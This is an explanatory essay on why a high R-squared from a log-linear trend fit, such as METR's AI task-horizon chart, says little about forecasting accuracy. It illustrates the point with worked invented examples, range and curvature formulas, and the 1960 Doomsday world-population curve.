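# Why a high R-squared on a log-linear fit says little about predictive validity

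## What R-squared measures when a line is fitted on a log axis

R-squared (R²), or the coefficient of determination, measures how closely a fitted line follows the data points. For an ordinary straight-line fit it runs from 0, when the line does no better than a flat line through the average, to 1, when the line passes through every point. It often appears on charts of technology trends as a mark of quality. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, plots the length of software task that AI models can complete against the models' release dates. A straight line fitted to the points on a logarithmic axis has an R² of at least 0.96. Because of how R² is calculated, such a high figure doesn't imply that the line will also predict well, though many readers will infer that it does.

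### The log axis and the least-squares line

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor every year, so it rises by the same height on the log axis each year and traces a straight line. If y = a × gᵗ, where g is the yearly growth factor, then log y = log a + t × log g, and the slope of the line is log g. With base-10 logarithms, one unit of height is a factor of ten, which scientists call a decade.

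A log-linear fit takes the logarithm of every value, then finds the least-squares line through the results. This is the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, which are the vertical gaps between the points and the line. Squaring gives one large gap more weight than several small ones. Because the gaps are in logarithms, a value of 2 where the line gives 1 counts exactly as much as a value of 1,000 where the line gives 500.

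### A calculation by hand

Suppose a quantity measured once a year takes the invented values 1, 8, 10, 100, 125 and 1,000, which span three orders of magnitude. The least-squares line through their base-10 logarithms starts at 0.101 and rises by 0.559 a year, so the fitted quantity grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year, doubling roughly every six and a half months.

| Year | Value | Log of value | Line, in logs | Residual | Line, as a value | Miss, as a multiple |
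|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.101 | −0.101 | 1.3 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.903 | 0.661 | +0.242 | 4.6 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.220 | −0.220 | 16.6 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 100 | 2.000 | 1.780 | +0.220 | 60.2 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 125 | 2.097 | 2.339 | −0.242 | 218 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.000 | 2.899 | +0.101 | 792 | 1.26 |

The formula for R² is:

R² = 1 − (residual variation ÷ total variation)

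Residual variation is the sum of the squared residuals, here 0.235. Total variation is the sum of the squared distances from a flat line at the average of the logarithms, 1.5, and equals 5.71. Dividing 0.235 by 5.71 gives 0.041, so R² is 1 − 0.041 = 0.959, or 0.96 after rounding.

Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) emphasise in *The out-of-sample R²* that the formula compares two predictors. One is the fitted line, and the other is a constant, the mean of the logged values, which in this example corresponds to about 32 on the original scale. An R² of 0.96 means that the line's sum of squared errors is 4% of the constant's. For a series that rose from 1 to 1,000, the constant is a very weak baseline.

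The line fitted to the six points in the table has an R² of 0.96, but it typically misses them by a factor of about 1.6, not by 4%. A residual on a log axis is the logarithm of the actual value divided by the line's value, so undoing the logarithm turns it into a multiple. A residual of 0.3, for example, is a factor of two, since 10 to the power 0.3 is almost exactly 2. For the six points, the typical residual (the square root of the average squared residual) is 0.198, and 10 to the power 0.198 is about 1.6. This is the line's residual factor, and the miss can be in either direction. In year 4, the line gives 218 where the measurement was 125, which is about 75% too high.

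### Three questions that one number seems to settle

A log-linear fit raises three separate questions: whether the line is close to the points, whether exponential growth is the right functional form (the right kind of curve), and how far the next forecasts will miss. Only the first is about the data in hand, and R² answers it only in relative terms. R² compares the misses with the spread of the data, so the same residual factor of 1.6 would give a much lower R² on a series that had risen less.

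R² provides very little information about functional form, because the sum of squares discards the order and signs of the residuals. The residuals in the table alternate in sign, as they might with random noise. Another invented series (0.69, 5.2, 27, 98, 247, 431) has the same least-squares line and the same R² of 0.96, but its growth slows every year, from a factor of about 7.5 in the first year to about 1.7 in the last. Its residuals are negative at first, positive in the middle and negative at the end, forming an arch that is easy to see on a plot of residuals against time. A statistics guide for engineers, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), therefore calls for a residual plot next to every R². It treats a U-shaped pattern as a sign that the model lacks a curved term, and an arch is the same pattern upside down.

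The line fitted to the slowing series gives a forecast of about 2,870 for year 6. If growth keeps slowing at the same pace, the measurement will be about 520, and the forecast will be too high by a factor of 5.5. If growth picks up again, the forecast may turn out to be accurate. R² is 0.96 in both cases because it is calculated from only the first six points, before year 6 is measured.

### Shalizi's case against R²

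Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further and tells his students that R² is close to useless. A student who didn't believe this posted about it on Reddit in October 2015, and the lecture reached a wider audience. Clay Ford, a consultant at the University of Virginia Library, turned its main claims into short simulations.

One claim is that a completely correct model can have an R² near zero. Ford generated 100 points from a true straight line, y = 2 + 1.2x, with x running from 1 to 10, added random noise, and fitted a straight line. He repeated this with more and more noise, raising its standard deviation from 0.5 to 20. The model was right every time, since the data came from a straight line, and R² sank towards zero all the same. (By the formula, the expected score falls from about 0.98 to about 0.02.)

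Conversely, a thoroughly wrong model can have a high R². Ford drew 50 values of x from a skewed distribution and set each y to within 20% of (x − 1)². A straight line fitted to this parabola had an R² of 0.85. Ford notes that a scatter plot would have revealed the error, so the example is a stronger argument against relying on R² alone than against calculating it at all.

Shalizi's objection about prediction error matters most for trend lines. Ford used the same true line and the same random noise twice, first with x between 1 and 10 and then with x between 1 and 2. The mean squared error (the average squared prediction error) was 0.647 both times, but R² fell from 0.94 to 0.15 because the range of x was narrower. An analyst comparing only the R² values would wrongly conclude that the first model predicts far better.

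Shalizi also dislikes the usual description of R² as the share of variance that a model "explains", because swapping the two variables leaves R² unchanged. Ford got 0.71 both from regressing y on x and from regressing x on y. Similarly, regressing the date on the logarithm of the six invented values again gives an R² of 0.96, although the values do not explain the date. "Accounts for" is a safer verb, provided that it refers only to the arithmetic above. Shalizi writes of R² as a whole that he has "never found a situation where it helped at all", and he thinks adjusted R², which corrects for the number of fitted parameters, fixes none of these problems.

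His warning about transformed data applies directly to log plots. An R² calculated on logarithms is not comparable with one calculated on the original values. The exponential curve in the table has an R² of 0.96 on the logarithms and 0.93 on the raw values, where the last measurement, 1,000, accounts for 82% of the total variation. Errors are measured as ratios on the log scale and as amounts on the raw scale. Either may be the sensible choice, but the gap between 0.96 and 0.93 is not evidence about which description of the growth is better.

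### What can be said for it

Shalizi's dismissal of R² is too sweeping if R² is put to a more modest use, which Christensen (2007) describes in *General Prediction Theory and the Role of R2*. In a population of cases, each with an x and a y, some straight-line rule predicts y from x best. The squared correlation between that rule's predictions and the actual values of y is a property of the population, and the R² from a sample estimates it. In that sense, R² measures predictive ability. Christensen argues that R² can also rank models that use the same predictors on the same data, because the spread of the data is the same for all of them and only their prediction errors differ.

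He agrees with the critics about goodness of fit. His example is a textbook data set, Hooker's measurements of atmospheric pressure and the boiling point of water. A straight line fitted to these data has an R² of about 0.992, but the residual plot shows, in his words, "a palpable lack of fit".

 

Christensen tries two ways to improve the model. Adding a squared term raises R² to 0.9984. Fitting a line to the logarithm of pressure and converting the result back into pressure gives 0.9983. Both new models fit well, but their R² values are less than 0.01 higher than that of the original model, which is visibly inadequate.

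Christensen's defence also depends on the x values being a random sample from the population being predicted, and on the observations being independent of one another. In a technology trend, x is the date. The sample contains only past dates and the forecasts are all for future ones, so no forecast falls within the population that R² describes. Independence is also doubtful, because successive products build on their predecessors. For such a series, his argument supports using R² to describe the period already observed, but not applying it to future dates.

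### Fit to old data and error on new data

In-sample fit is how closely a curve matches the data used to fit it, and out-of-sample error is how far the curve misses other data. *3.4 Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of a forecasting textbook, warns that a model which fits its training data well will not necessarily forecast well. The checklist of 32 principles in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* goes further, telling forecasters not to use R² at all and not to choose a time-series model by its in-sample fit.

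A hindcast is the natural way to measure out-of-sample error for a trend. The analyst fits the model only to data up to some past date, forecasts what followed and compares the forecast with what happened. Each forecast has a lead time, which is how far ahead it reaches. An error in the slope causes a larger forecast error at longer lead times, and the textbook section advises a test period at least as long as the longest forecast anyone wants to make.

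The six points in the table allow a small hindcast. A line fitted to years 0 to 3 has an R² of 0.93 and a residual factor of 1.6. It predicts 316 for year 4 and 1,287 for year 5, while the measured values are 125 and 1,000, so the forecasts are too high by factors of 2.5 and 1.3. Two forecasts from invented data prove nothing about trends in general, but they show that the error one year ahead can be well above the typical error within the sample.

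Analysts can also calculate R² on new data. Hawinkel and colleagues point out that this out-of-sample R² falls below zero when the average of the old data would have predicted better than the model. It needs careful interpretation for a rising series. In the miniature hindcast it is 0.97, higher than the in-sample score, even though the forecast missed by a factor of 2.5. The score is high because it compares the model with a flat prediction, the average of the first four logarithms. That average corresponds to a value of about 9.5, which is wrong by a factor of more than 100 in year 5. Hawinkel and colleagues' derivation assumes that new observations have the same average as old ones, and growth breaks that assumption. For a trend, the forecast error at a given lead time, stated as a multiple, is more informative.

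## Why almost any series that rises by orders of magnitude scores near one

The flat baseline raises in-sample R², just as it raised the out-of-sample R² in the small hindcast. The further a series rises, the worse a flat line fits it, so R² goes up even when the fitted line comes no closer to the points. For measurements at evenly spaced dates, a formula gives the size of the effect.

### The range formula

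Suppose a quantity grows exponentially, with random scatter around the trend. On a base-10 log axis, the trend rises D decades (factors of ten) between the first date and the last. Let s be the standard deviation of the residuals, also in decades. If the points typically miss the trend by a factor of two, s = 0.30.

Let time run from 0 at the start of the record to 1 at the end, so that the trend stands D × t above its starting height at time t. Many evenly spaced times between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12. The heights of the trend line therefore have a variance of D²/12, and the scatter adds s² to it. R² is the line's share of the total:

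R² = (D²/12) ÷ (D²/12 + s²) = D² ÷ (D² + 12s²)

Putting numbers into the formula gives these scores for three sizes of miss:

| Decades spanned (D) | R², residual factor 1.5 | R², residual factor 2 | R², residual factor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

With a residual factor of two, R² is 0.48 for a series that spans one decade and 0.97 for one that spans six. R² depends only on the ratio of D to s, so a residual factor of four over six decades gives the same R², 0.89, as a factor of two over three decades. An R² of 0.96 implies a residual factor of about 1.15 if the series spans one decade, 1.5 for three decades, 2.3 for six and 3.9 for ten.

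The formula is an approximation for long records. When there are n evenly spaced dates, counting both ends, they are a little more spread out than the figure of 1/12 implies, so the corrected formula multiplies D² by (n + 1)/(n − 1) in both places. For the six invented values in the previous section, whose fitted line rises 2.8 decades, the approximation gives an R² of 0.94 and the corrected formula gives the true value of 0.96. With twenty dates, the correction adds about 10% to D², which barely changes an R² that is already high.

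### What statisticians have said about range

Statisticians already know this. Shalizi's lecture notes for Carnegie Mellon University (2015) contain the general formula, in which the squared slope times the variance of x replaces D²/12. He advises looking at mean squared error instead of R-squared, or better, at an estimate of out-of-sample error.

Gerald Hahn's 1973 paper *The coefficient of determination exposed!* demonstrates this with a simulation. Hahn generated 110 observations from a straight line plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, with x running from 10 to 20. The line fitted to all 110 had an R² of 0.89. When he refitted it using only the 30 observations with x between 14 and 16, R² dropped to 0.21, even though the same underlying line and noise level had produced both sets of points.

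Hahn also gives the theoretically expected scores, 0.91 and 0.40. The corrected range formula reproduces both if his data consist of ten observations at each whole number, so the rest of the drop, from 0.40 to 0.21, was chance. He warned that a large R² might only reflect an "unrealistically large range of variation" in the data. Hahn was writing for chemists, who choose the range of their experiments, whereas the range in a technology chart comes from the historical record. People usually draw such a chart on a log axis because that range is enormous.

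Actuaries ran into this problem with the trend lines they fit to past insurance claims to project future costs. Many of them judged those lines by R². Fonticella's *The Usefulness of the R2 Statistic* repeats an example from Barclay's *A Statistical Note on Trend Factors* (1991). Barclay drew ten random numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a variance of 1. A line fitted to them was almost flat and had an R² of 0.024. He then added 0 to the first number, 1 to the second, and so on up to 9 for the tenth. A line fitted to the new numbers had an R² of 0.952.

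The residuals are identical in the two cases, so their squares sum to 4.460 in both. Adding a straight line to the data changes the fitted slope by the slope of that line and leaves every residual unchanged. Fonticella thinks the line with the high R² is unlikely to forecast the next observations any better than the line with the low one. He interprets R² as a measure of how clearly the slope differs from zero. That is useful when the slope is in doubt, but a thousandfold rise already makes clear that the slope is positive.

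In the University of Virginia Library's simulation, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.15 with no change in the mean squared error. The formula also closely matches these values, giving 0.94 and 0.16.

Cornell and Berger (1987), in *Factors that Influence the Value of the Coefficient of Determination*, show that the score depends not only on the range of the x values but also on their arrangement within it, the number of repeat observations and the variation among them. In a technology trend the x values are dates, and their spacing changes the score even when the residuals stay the same size. By the same kind of calculation as before, a series that spans three orders of magnitude with a residual factor of two scores 0.89 if the dates are evenly spaced and 0.96 if half of them fall at the very start and half at the very end. It scores 0.85 if measurements start from almost nothing and become steadily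 more frequent, as they often do when a field attracts attention.

A series that doesn't rise much can have a low R² even when the fitted curve misses by little. Shalizi gives an example in a 2012 blog post, *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed*. He fitted a flexible smooth curve to daily deaths in Chicago from 1987 to 2000, excluding accidents, with the date as the only predictor. The curve missed by just over 12 deaths a day, and its R² was about a third. The standard deviation of the daily count was therefore only about 15, so even a small miss was a large share of the variation. Shalizi suggests that "variance retained" describes R² better than "variance explained", because fitting a line smooths the data and R² is the share of the variance that remains. When nearly all of the variance comes from one long climb, almost any upward-sloping line will retain most of it.

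The econometrics study notes *Spurious regression* similarly warn that R² can be artificially high whenever the variable being predicted has a trend. Wooldridge (1991), in *A note on computing r-squared and adjusted r-squared*, covers how to calculate R² for trending and seasonal data. The usual remedy is to remove the trend first and measure how much of the remaining variation the predictors explain. That works for a model of, say, wages or house prices. But the date is the only predictor in a log-linear trend fit, and it explains none of the variation that remains once the trend is removed, so the corrected R² is zero for every such fit.

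### Scores without any growth

The range formula assumed exponential growth. A high score doesn't require that, or growth of any kind.

If you draw a thousand random numbers from a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithms follow the normal bell curve) and plot them on a log axis in the order you drew them, they form a shapeless band, and a fitted line has an R² of about 0.001. If you then sort the same numbers from smallest to largest and plot them against their rank on the same axis, the R² is about 0.955.

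The exact limit for a long list is 3/π, and the derivation is short. Rescale the logarithms to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After sorting, each number's rank, as a fraction of the list, is simply the share of the bell curve that lies below it. These fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. Their covariance with the rescaled logarithms works out at 1/(2√π), or about 0.28. R² for a straight line is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

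R² = (1/(4π)) ÷ (1/12) = 3/π ≈ 0.955

Rescaling removes the width of the bell curve, so R-squared is the same whether the numbers span two orders of magnitude or twenty.

Sorting produced the entire trend in this list, so the fitted line is useless for prediction. Extended to the next rank, the line puts the logarithm of the 1,001st number about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. A new draw would be at least that high only about one time in 22.

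Charting technological progress using only record-setting systems, such as the fastest computer so far or the best score yet on a benchmark, is similar to sorting the data and treating the ranks as years. A system enters the series only if it beats every earlier one, so the series can't fall, whatever the underlying technology is doing.

In an invented example, twelve systems released one a year score 4, 30, 2, 9, 60, 1, 15, 3, 25, 200, 6 and 10. A log-linear fit to all twelve has an R² of 0.05, and the scores show no convincing trend. Four of the scores, 4, 30, 60 and 200, were records when they appeared, in years 0, 1, 4 and 9. A fit to those four alone has an R² of 0.81 and shows growth of 44% a year. Selecting only the records raised R² by guaranteeing a rise and by removing all the systems that fell far below the line.

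Charting records is useful because people often want to know what the best available system can do, and in the example the best did improve, from 4 to 200. How often records are set is also informative in a way that R² isn't. If every system comes from the same unchanging pool, the expected number of records among n systems is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is 3.1 for 12 systems, 5.2 for 100 and only 7.5 for 1,000. So if a field produces the same number of systems each year and keeps setting records at a steady pace, its pool is improving.

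Even a steady pace of records may not show improvement if the number of attempts is growing exponentially. The expected number of records rises with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so records would arrive at a steady pace even if the pool of attempts never got better. If the pool also had a long enough upper tail (a power law, for instance), the record value would tend to grow exponentially too. A log-linear trend would then fit well, even though the growth came from more people trying.

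Some series drift upwards without any selection. On a log axis, a random walk is a quantity multiplied each period by a random factor that is as likely to shrink it as to grow it. According to *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, regressing a trendless random walk on time gives an R² of around 0.44, however long the series is. The standard tests for a trend are also strongly biased towards finding one in such data. A score of 0.44 is well below one, but an analyst who assumed independent errors would expect a score close to zero from a process with no direction.

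Very short series can score high by luck. Hahn calculates that with three observations of two unrelated variables, R² has a one in ten chance of reaching 0.9756. With ten observations, it has the same chance of reaching 0.30. Luck could therefore plausibly explain a near-perfect line through three or four points but is unlikely to explain one through ten, whereas sorting and selection can raise R² in a series of any length.

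### How little a bend costs

Noise lowers R², at least when the range is modest, but a wrong functional form barely affects it. Fitting a straight line to a smooth, noise-free curve shows this most clearly.

Suppose a quantity rises from 1 to 1,000 over some period, an increase of three orders of magnitude, and its logarithm grows as the square root of time. Growth is very fast at first and keeps slowing, so the quantity covers 2.1 of the three orders of magnitude in the first half of the period and 0.9 in the second. A straight line fitted to the logarithm still has an R² of exactly 0.96.

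If the curve continues for another period of the same length, the quantity reaches about 17,500. The line predicts 398,000, which is too high by a factor of 23. Within the sample, the residual factor was only 1.4.

Next, suppose that the logarithm grows as the square of time, so that growth keeps speeding up. The straight-line fit has an R² of 0.94. One period later, the quantity is 10¹², but the line predicts about 316,000. The forecast is too low by 6.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about three million.

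Both results are instances of a general rule. If the logarithm grows as time to the power k, with many evenly spaced dates and no noise, then:

R² = 3(2k + 1) ÷ (k + 2)²

Exponential growth is the case k = 1, where R² is 1. Curves that bend less than the two above have an even higher R², but their forecasts are still badly wrong. The table shows forecast errors one further period ahead for a series that rose a thousandfold during the fitted period.

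| Logarithm grows as | R² | Residual factor in the sample | Forecast one period later |
|---|---|---|---|
| time to the power 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.4 | 23 times too high |
| time to the power 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 7.5 times too high |
| time (exponential growth) | 1.00 | 1.0 | correct |
| time to the power 1.5 | 0.98 | 1.3 | 450 times too low |
| time squared | 0.94 | 1.7 | 3 million times too low |

The scores are high because R² compares squared deviations. In the square-root example, the curve typically departs from the fitted line by 0.14 decades, while the values have a standard deviation of 0.71 decades. The departure is about a fifth of the spread, and a fifth squared is 4%, so the bend lowers R² by only about 0.04.

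D doesn't appear in the formula for k, so a wider range doesn't reduce the effect of curvature on R² as it does the effect of noise. If the square-root curve spans six decades instead of three, R² stays at 0.96, but every error, measured in decades, doubles. The forecast one period later is then too high by a factor of more than 500.

Together, the two effects can give an incorrect fit a higher R² than a correct one. By the range formula, an exponential measured with a residual factor of two scores 0.89 over three orders of magnitude, and every non-exponential curve in the table scores higher. An analyst who trusted the trend with the best R² would pick a line that is about to fail over a correct one because the correct one had noisier measurements.

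Adding a significance test doesn't help. The usual one for a fitted line is the F test, which, as Shalizi explains in his notes for Carnegie Mellon University, only compares a sloping line with a flat one and assumes that some straight line is right. He simulated 200 points from a parabola with random noise, fitted a straight line and ran the test, and repeated this ten thousand times. The largest p-value (the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the true slope were zero) was around 10⁻³⁵. Such small p-values are strong evidence against a flat line, but they don't show that the relationship is linear.

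### Rises that score badly

There are series that climb by many orders of magnitude and still score low. The clearest is a single jump. Suppose a quantity stays at one level, leaps to a higher one and remains there, and let p be the fraction of the record that lies after the leap. The squared correlation between such a step and evenly spaced dates is:

R² = 3p(1 − p)

The height of the jump cancels out of R², so a tenfold jump and a millionfold jump get the same score. R² is highest, at 0.75, when the jump comes at the midpoint. It falls to 0.56 when a quarter of the record remains after the jump, and to 0.14 when only a twentieth remains. In that last case the series may span six orders of magnitude, but the least-squares line has to pass close to the long flat stretch and ends far below the final points.

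Sorting doesn't always produce a score near one either. In a Pareto distribution, which people often use for city sizes and large fortunes, most values are near the minimum and a few are extremely large. Even the logarithms are skewed, so sorted Pareto values plotted on a log axis against rank rise gradually for most of the list and then very steeply at the end. Their score is about 0.75. The formula for k also gives exactly 0.75 for time to the fourth power.

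In these exceptions, most of the rise happens in a small part of the record, or all of it happens at once. "Almost any" rising series therefore means any series whose rise is reasonably spread out, with misses that are small compared with the rise. If the misses grow in proportion to the range, as they do when a series has a bigger jump, a wider range doesn't raise the score.

Even a rise that is spread very roughly over the period can give a high R². Consider a staircase with m levels of equal length and equal steps between them on the log axis. For evenly spaced dates, R² is 1 − 1/m². Two levels give the 0.75 of the single jump at the midpoint, three give 0.89, four give 0.94 and five give 0.96. A quantity that rose ten-thousandfold in four evenly spaced tenfold jumps would have the same R² as the six invented values in the previous section. The fitted line would show it growing by a steady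 percentage every year, even though it didn't grow at all in most years.

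## Why a good fit cannot tell exponential growth from its rivals

The staircase's score of 0.96 is awkward for anyone who cites R² as evidence about the form of growth. People seldom write out the reasoning behind such a citation, but it goes like this:

1. An exponential fits the data very well.
2. If growth had some other form, an exponential would fit badly.
3. Therefore growth is exponential.

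The argument is valid, and on most trend charts nobody disputes that the exponential fits well, but the premise that a wrong form would fit badly is weak. A high R-squared favours exponential growth over a rival only if the rival would probably have scored lower. That is frequently untrue of the rivals people propose most often, which are a logistic, a piecewise trend and a hyperbola.

### A logistic that has not visibly bent

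A logistic curve has the equation:

N = K ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = r × (t − t₀)

N is the present level, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when N is half of K. Long before t₀, x is a large negative number, so e⁻ˣ is enormous and the 1 beside it hardly matters. The curve is then almost identical to the exponential E = K × eˣ. Dividing the logistic by this early exponential gives the gap between them:

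N ÷ E = 1 ÷ (1 + eˣ) = 1 − N/K

The last step works because N/K equals eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ). So the logistic falls below its early exponential by a factor that depends only on N/K, the fraction of the ceiling it has reached.

| Present level, as a share of the ceiling | Early exponential is too high by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 10 |

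If the points typically differ from the trend by a factor of 1.5 or 2, as in the earlier examples, a gap of 1.33 is too small to stand out from the scatter. The gap is also that large only at the latest point. It was 1.14 when the series was at an eighth of its ceiling.

Least-squares fitting makes the bend even harder to see, because it tilts the line to fit all the points rather than just the early exponential growth. For example, a noiseless logistic curve with a ceiling of 2,000 has its inflection point at 1,000. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of its values from 1 to 1,000 has an R² of 0.998 with closely spaced measurements and 0.997 with only a dozen. The line is typically off by a factor of 1.1, and its largest error is at the last point, where it gives 1,424 instead of 1,000. Its growth rate is 94% of the early rate, but the true rate has fallen to half the early rate by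 the end of the record.

After the same amount of time passes again, the quantity has risen only to 1,999, just under its ceiling. The line has reached about 1.8 million, so the forecast is too high by a factor of about 900.

Scatter in real data removes even the small difference between an R² of 0.998 and a perfect 1. With a residual factor of 1.5 around the true curve, this logistic has an expected R² of 0.96. By the range formula, a true exponential that rises a thousandfold with the same scatter also has an expected R² of 0.96. An analyst therefore cannot tell from an R² of 0.96 whether growth will continue or is about to level off.

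### Growth that has already stopped

The logistic at least keeps growing until the end of the record. A piecewise trend can stop dead and still score well. Suppose that a quantity rises steadily on the log axis for a fraction c of the record and stays flat for the rest. With evenly spaced dates and no noise, the straight-line fit has this score:

R² = c × (3 − 2c)² ÷ (4 − 3c)

If growth stops three quarters of the way through, R² is 27/28, or about 0.964. It is 0.997 if growth stops nine tenths of the way through, 0.93 at two thirds and 0.80 at the halfway point. As with the single jump, the height of the rise does not affect R².

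For instance, a quantity might climb from 1 to 1,000 over six years and then stay at 1,000 for two. A log-linear fit to all eight years has an R² of 0.96 and shows growth by a factor of 2.6 every year. The fitted value at the end of the record is about 3,650, and two years later, if the plateau lasts, the forecast is 25 times too high. A reader would see the plateau on a chart, but couldn't detect it from the growth rate and R² alone.

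A change in the growth rate lowers R² even less. If the rate doubles exactly halfway through, R² is 36/37, or 0.973. If it halves instead, R² is the same, because the second chart is the first one rotated 180 degrees. For a thousandfold rise, the line's forecast one full period later is 18 times too low in the accelerating case and 18 times too high in the slowing one. So an R² of 0.97 doesn't rule out that a trend has recently sped up or slowed down.

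### The Doomsday curve

The third rival, hyperbolic growth, is faster than any exponential. It has the form N = C ÷ (T − t), where C is a constant and T is a fixed date. The quantity doubles each time the remaining time halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the quantity becomes infinite at T.

The best-known case is the world population curve in *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960). They assumed that cooperation could speed up population growth. Animals in a crowded habitat compete, which slows their growth, but humans communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow even faster. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, the population follows a hyperbola.

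To test this, they gathered 24 estimates of world population for dates between the year 0 and 1958, and fitted the curve by least squares. They obtained N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ τ⁰·⁹⁹, where τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The root-mean-square deviation was about 7%, far smaller than the scatter in most technology trends. With that deviation and a rise of about 28-fold in the fitted curve over the period, the range formula gives an R² of roughly 0.995 on their double-logarithmic plot, if the estimates were evenly spaced along it.

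The curve also seemed stable. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures available to him, would have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The curve did well at first. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that hyperbolic growth consistently beat conventional demographic projections, which kept underestimating population in the 1960s and 1970s. Willms' *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was still ahead of the predicted schedule.

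The curve and the actual population then diverged. The table compares the curve with the dates on which the United Nations marked each new billion, and with the figure of about 8.3 billion that HeadTopics' *Weltuntergang 2026* gives for doomsday.

| Date | World population | Doomsday curve |
|---|---|---|
| July 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion |
| October 1999 | 6 billion | 6.8 billion |
| October 2011 | 7 billion | 12 billion |
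| November 2022 | 8 billion | 45 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | 8.3 billion | infinite |

The annual growth rate of the world population peaked at over 2% in 1963 and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026). If population had followed the hyperbola, the rate would have kept rising.

Von Foerster and colleagues defended their forecast partly by arguing that it extrapolated only 4% beyond the last observation. That is about right in years, since the forecast adds 69 years to 1,958. But the curve doubles each time the time remaining until the forecast date halves, so those 69 years contain infinitely many doublings, compared with fewer than five in the whole record. They also found that, extended backwards, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

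It is unclear how seriously von Foerster and his coauthors meant the prediction. The date is von Foerster's birthday, and he had trained as a magician. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, by the historian MacEachern, connects that training with the paper's stagecraft. When mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", von Foerster and his coauthors stood by their mathematics, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Even if the prediction was a joke, the example holds, because the data and the fit were real and textbooks cited the equation for decades, usually at face value.

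The case also shows that a poor fit can sometimes be evidence against exponential growth. If someone sampled the Doomsday curve at even intervals from the year 0 to 1958 and fitted a straight line to the logarithms, R² would be only 0.87, because the hyperbola bends sharply near its vertical part. An analyst in 1958 would have been justified in concluding that population had grown faster than exponentially over the past two millennia.

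That conclusion about the past was no guide to 2026. The formula implies growth of about 1.4% a year in 1958. Holding that rate constant from the curve's 1958 value gives 7.3 billion for November 2026, about 12% too low. So an exponential, the form that the long record counted against, would have forecast 2026 well. But it had to start from the recent growth rate, because an exponential fitted to the full two millennia of data would have predicted less than a billion.

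Nautilus reports Birchenall's explanation that the authors assumed the demographic conditions of their own time were permanent. He adds that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated from Neolithic trends would have expected the population to reach its present size by the year 1000. Vesti.bg's *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026) reports, in Bulgarian translation, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen's judgment that von Foerster was right about the past but wrong about the future.

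### Why the higher score doesn't settle it

An exponential's R² can't establish on its own that growth is exponential. Fitting several forms and using the highest R² to choose between them also has two problems.

Extra parameters raise R² whether or not they correspond to anything. A log-linear fit has two parameters, a starting level and a growth rate. A logistic adds a ceiling, and as the ceiling goes to infinity the logistic turns into an exponential. Logistics can therefore come as close as you like to any exponential, so the best logistic can't fit the same logarithms worse than the best exponential does. The same is true of a piecewise trend, which becomes a single straight line when both segments have the same slope. An analyst could therefore say before seeing any data that the logistic would have a higher R² than the exponential.

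If growth really is exponential with independent, normally distributed scatter, adding one useless term to a log-linear fit of n points reduces the residual variation by a fraction 1/(n − 2) on average. With a dozen points that is a tenth, enough to raise an R² of 0.960 to 0.964. A term whose position the analyst can choose freely, such as the date of a break, reduces it more, because the fit uses whichever position best matches the noise.

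The other problem is that analysts usually fit exponentials to the logarithms of the data but often fit logistics to the raw values, and, as Shalizi warned, R² values from the two scales are not comparable. In *Predictability*, a study of epidemic forecasting, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted their model on a log scale because a linear scale would have given later dates more weight.

The definition of R² becomes ambiguous when a curve is fitted on one scale and assessed on another. For a straight line fitted by least squares, one minus the ratio of residual to total variation always equals the squared correlation between fitted and actual values. For a curve fitted to logarithms and converted back, the two can differ. The exponential fitted to the six invented values at the start of the report has an R² of 0.93 on the raw values by the usual formula, one minus the ratio, but its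 squared correlation with them is 0.97.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's time horizons by minimizing mean squared error on the raw values. METR calculated its R² on the logarithms of the horizons, so the R² values of the two fits would not be comparable. A fair comparison needs the same data points, scale and measure of error for every candidate curve, and even then it measures only how well each curve describes the past.

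### Evidence that separates the forms better

The simplest check is to plot the residuals against time. The residuals from the three-decade logistic form an arch, like those from the slowing series near the start of the report, and the largest is at the latest date, where the point falls below the line. The plateau also ends with points below the line. Accelerating growth produces the opposite pattern.

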